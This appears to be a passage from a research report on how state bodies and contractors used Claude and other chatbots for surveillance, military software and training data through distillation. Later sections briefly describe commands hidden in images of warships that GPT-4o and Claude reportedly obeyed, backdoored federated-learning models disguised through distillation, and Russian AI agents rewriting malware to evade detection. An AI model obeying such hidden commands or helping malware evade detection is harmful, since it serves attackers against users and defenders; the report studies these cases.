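| Possible training data | Sorted social media users and invented others | A commercial surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it (no level given) |

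Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable or new, so the table cannot show how common each kind of use is. None of them involves a state body testing its own model against Claude. The "benchmark" in the anti-torpedo case compared weapons rather than AI models.

### Claude in place of analysts

Several Chinese security bodies used Claude to do the work of staff. In the operation against religious leaders, one person ran four streams of work at once. Claude filled in templates with each target's scandals, dealings with China, and weaknesses officials could exploit. Anthropic reported that a unit had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which produced thousands of investigations a month.

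The cyber police unit made Claude part of a working system. It gave Claude Code "custom skills", written instructions that Claude loads for a particular task. The unit used Claude Code to collect web content automatically, search a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. This was a state AI system, but its AI was Claude, and the unit lost access to it when Anthropic banned the unit's accounts.

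A local Chinese state security bureau wrote an internal manual on using AI, based on its own daily routine. The manual includes a prompt that tells Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. It only teaches officers to use a chatbot, so it isn't evidence that the bureau was developing AI.

Output from ordinary work can still be used as training data later. The contractor who wrote briefings had Claude score 15 to 30 or more articles a day for political sensitivity. At 30 a day, six months of work would produce 5,400 scored articles, which could be enough to train a small model to do the scoring without Claude. For comparison, the civilian researchers in Shanghai who distilled o1 started with about 5,000 answers. Anthropic does not report that the contractor trained a model, though it would not normally see such training.

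### Software with another model inside

The most clearly military of the Chinese cases is the air-defence software. The researcher had Claude help build about 16 modules, over 12 versions, for planning how to jam radars and disable air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to targets in Taiwan. Anthropic used account metadata and content flagged by its safeguards to link this person to several Chinese research institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, but it did not publish the metadata or the content.

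The researcher connected the software to a language model on an internal network, not to Claude. Anthropic does not name that model or say who trained it. A military planner has an obvious reason to use an internal model, since every request to Claude would reveal something about the plan to an American company. As far as is known, Claude helped only with the software around the model. The researcher could also have trained the model on Claude's answers, but Anthropic does not allege this.

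The consultant in Mali, a country few people would count among America's adversaries, worked in a similar way. The consultant used a single Claude subscription to design a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledged that this did not affect the finished platform, which uses models running on the customer's own computers.

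OpenAI had described the same division of labour in February 2025. It banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had used ChatGPT to debug and advertise a tool for monitoring protests in the West. The users claimed the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, and it appeared to run on Meta's Llama. In October 2025, OpenAI banned more accounts with suspected links to Chinese government bodies. Their users had asked for help with proposals for systems to monitor social media and track Uyghurs' travel. These proposals are weaker evidence than code because many proposed systems are never built.

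The Russian drone project went furthest in building a new military AI. Its developers had Claude Code write and test software for drones that could choose targets and attack without a human decision. They used a rented computer to train an image-recognition model to distinguish enemy from Russian equipment. They also planned to put a small language model on the drones to choose among basic actions.

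The image-recognition model learned from combat footage that the developers had collected online, not from Claude's answers. Anthropic does not say where the small language model came from or whether the developers had trained it further. Anthropic could not verify the developers' claim that they had money from Russia's defence ministry and two state technology programmes. If the claim is true, the Russian state paid for a weapon that Claude helped to program, which would be serious but would not be distillation.

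### The surveillance vendor's corpus

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that someone was using to build a commercial surveillance platform. It concluded that the user worked for, or on behalf of, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. This conclusion has some outside support, because the platform resembles one in an S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked Colombian military files in 2023.

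The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each finding. Claude also wrote posts in four languages in the voices of people who probably did not exist, some of whom supported Iran's government and some of whom opposed it.

Both kinds of output would make useful training data. A small model could learn from the labelled posts to sort Iranians by their politics, and the invented posts could supply examples of groups that rarely appear in the real ones. In one caption, Anthropic describes a list of account names as "seeded into the synthetic training corpus", and in another it mentions the user's classifier.

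These captions are the only public evidence of a training purpose. Anthropic does not say how big the corpus was, how much of it Claude wrote, which model it was for, or whether anyone trained on it. The company found the project at a pilot stage and does not think anyone had used the names in an operation.

A provider would struggle to notice such a project from its size. At 25 posts per request, the user could label 10,000 posts with 400 requests, which a programming tool might send for one busy developer in a few days. The large counts that Anthropic has published for Chinese companies are a poor guide to what a security service would need, because a company that wants a better general model may collect millions of answers, while a police force may need only enough to sort posts into six groups.

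The customer is unknown too. Claude wrote the platform's briefings in formal Arabic, in the style of government documents, and Anthropic thinks they were probably for customers in the Gulf. If a Gulf government was paying, then a state's contractor was producing training data, but that state was probably not a hostile one.

### A PLA unit that trained on GPT-3.5's answers

Anyone can read research papers, so they avoid one weakness of the providers' reports. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, Cheung (2026) reviewed dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers for the Jamestown Foundation and found several by military authors.

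The clearest case comes from Unit 96941 of the PLA. *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports training a small open model on answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to describe a piece of computer code in a short sentence. According to Cheung, the researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. All six authors belong to the unit, so it is clear who trained the model and whom they worked for.

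It is less clear whether the unit used an OpenAI account. The abstract of its paper follows, almost sentence for sentence, the abstract of an earlier American paper, *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023). That paper describes the same kind of project, carried out at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. Both abstracts start from the problem that programmers must send their code to an untrusted third party to use products like ChatGPT. Both propose instead to train an open model with 350 million parameters on GPT-3.5's output.

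In June 2023, Su and McMillan asked GPT-3.5 for one-sentence descriptions of 2.15 million pieces of open-source Java code. They discarded about 20,000 replies that were empty or not in English and released the rest as a dataset. The Chinese unit could have downloaded this dataset without sending OpenAI a request. The abstract of the paper by You and colleagues does not give the source or number of their training examples.

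The quality of the American data would have made this attractive. In 80% of cases, 15 programmers preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions of code to those written by the code's own developers. The dataset is also large compared with the alleged campaigns. In one month, two academics openly collected about 14 times as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026.

An army has a particular reason to distil a narrow skill like this one. It can't send secret software to OpenAI, but it can train a small model on descriptions of public code and then run that model on its secret code offline, without an account. OpenAI would see, at most, harmless questions about open-source programs. This motive is plausible, but the abstract does not mention military code or any plan to use the model in the army.

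The unit's role is also uncertain. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because its number begins with 96. Reuters associated it with intelligence and cyber work. The paper is still the best public example of a state body training its own model on an American chatbot's answers, but it involves only one old model and one modest task, and the work may not have involved an account.

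### Weaker examples from the same literature

A second paper involves the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. In *基于思维链的大语言模型知识蒸馏* ("Knowledge distillation of large language models based on chain of thought"), Li, Pu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the reasoning of a large one, which Cheung identifies as OpenAI's InstructGPT. He reports that the researchers generated eight responses to each question and corrected weaker ones by hand.

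Four of the five authors worked at Xidian University, a civilian institution, and one at a counterterrorism laboratory of the Armed Police's engineering university. The abstract describes common-sense and mathematical reasoning, not policing, and does not name the teacher model. If Cheung is right that the teacher was an OpenAI model, a researcher from a security force helped to distil it in or before 2024. That would not show that the force received the resulting model or had any use for it.

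Cheung also describes how researchers at the North University of China, which has its roots in the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a small text classifier. They suggested that it could help monitor social media and moderate content. The university is not a military body, and commercial websites also routinely moderate content, so the link to a security service is at most a proposal.

Cheung's footnote for this example appears to cite the wrong paper, one on attacking image-reading models in military command systems. Three of his footnotes seem to have been swapped, and the right source is probably a paper on classifying text with limited hardware. The mix-up doesn't mean his description is wrong.

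The paper on command systems is probably the source of another example, which is closer to testing than training. Researchers at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, which has close ties to the defence industry, hid written commands in pictures of tanks and warships. GPT-4o and two versions of Claude reportedly followed the commands. Such a test needs access to the models, but no more than a few hundred requests. Its results could help an army protect its own image-reading systems or deceive an opponent's.

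Some of the other papers are weaker evidence than Cheung suggests. One from the University of Science and Technology of China is about backdoors in federated learning, a method in which several parties train one model together, as its title and Cheung's own footnote show. He cites it as an attempt to hide distillation. The paper describes using distillation to make a tampered model look normal to the other parties, which has little to do with copying Claude through chatbot accounts.

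A group from the Air Force Engineering University and other military institutions distilled several models to build a stand-in for a closed model, then used the stand-in to develop attacks. Cheung concludes that the purpose was to train tools for adversarial distillation. However, building a stand-in is also a standard way to study how to fool a model. Cheung also does not say that any of the distilled models was a commercial chatbot.

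He argues that the published work shows only the minimum of what China can do, because papers appear a year or two after the experiments and institutions have reasons to keep distillation secret. Both points are sensible, but military researchers may also have lost interest in American accounts since 2024, because they can now download strong Chinese models. Most of the papers he found on surveillance and public security seem to use Chinese models as teachers. One group at a state-owned electronics company shrank security models to run in street cameras and pick out faces in a crowd.

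### ChatBIT needed no account

ChatBIT, a better-known Chinese military model, shows how an army can use American AI without a provider seeing anything. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described it in June 2024, and The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on it that November. The researchers had adapted Llama 2 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Reuters put the specialised training data at only 100,000 records of military dialogue.

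Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no account to close to enforce them. ChatBIT is therefore good evidence that PLA researchers wanted to build on American AI, but it is not evidence that they harvested a chatbot's answers. Daily Maverick (2024), which carried the same Reuters report, mentions another paper from that June in which researchers used Llama for "intelligence policing", which means analyzing large amounts of data to help police make decisions.

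ChatBIT's developers may still have used an account in a minor way, to compare their model with GPT-4. They claimed that ChatBIT performed about 90% as well as GPT-4, according to Tom's Hardware, but did not explain how they had tested it or whether anyone used it in the field. They would have needed access to GPT-4 if they ran it themselves, but they could instead have copied published scores.

Recorded Future went further than these papers in 2025, when it assessed that the PLA and China's defence industry had very likely used OpenAI's models. At that time, OpenAI had not published the weights of a new language model since GPT-2 in 2019, so anyone who wanted a recent one needed an account, a cloud service or a reseller. But an intelligence tool can send queries to GPT-4 and display the replies without anyone training a model on them. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence of use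 than of distillation.

The army now has less need for commercial chatbot accounts, since a contractor can download the models for the DeepSeek-based systems described in the requests that McFaul and Bresnick collected. If the army trains on a downloaded model's answers, no provider can cut off its access partway through or secretly alter the answers. Claude or GPT would still be worth the trouble for tasks they do clearly better, but a free model may be good enough for sorting posts or describing code.

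### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The evidence on the other three countries is mostly about hacking, surveillance and fraud. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that a small part of the distillation it saw came from Russia, but press accounts of its memo do not connect that activity to the Russian state.

The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report used AI at every stage of its operations. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers who the American and British governments say belong to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

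The group acquired military AI technology by stealing a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and it spent several days working out how the system was built. A state that breaks into a drone maker gets a product that it would have to build itself if it relied on Claude's answers.

Anthropic linked 16 accounts to the two Iranian security units. Both units connected their tools to a central case system called Arman, which holds people's national ID numbers, beliefs, criminal records and social media accounts. One unit used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic describes the purpose as surveillance, though the results could also have served as labels for training a model. Another user, working near one of the units, set up custom skills that made Claude imitate three Iranian writers for propaganda. These skills change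 how Claude responds but do not create a new model.

A different Iranian user came closer to building AI for the state, having Claude design parts of a mass surveillance platform that reads car number plates and intercepts mobile phone identifiers. Reading number plates usually takes an image-recognition model, but Anthropic does not say which model the platform used or what it was trained on. Anthropic calls the user "Iran-nexus", a vaguer attribution than it gives the two security units, and states no level of confidence.

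None of the cases in the report's surveillance and weapons chapters involves North Korea. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at American companies, which earned money for the government. Google has reported North Korean hackers using Gemini. Neither company described these users as training a model on the answers. But both were looking for fraud and hacking, and a North Korean laboratory that collected a few thousand answers to mathematics questions through a reseller would probably look like any other customer.
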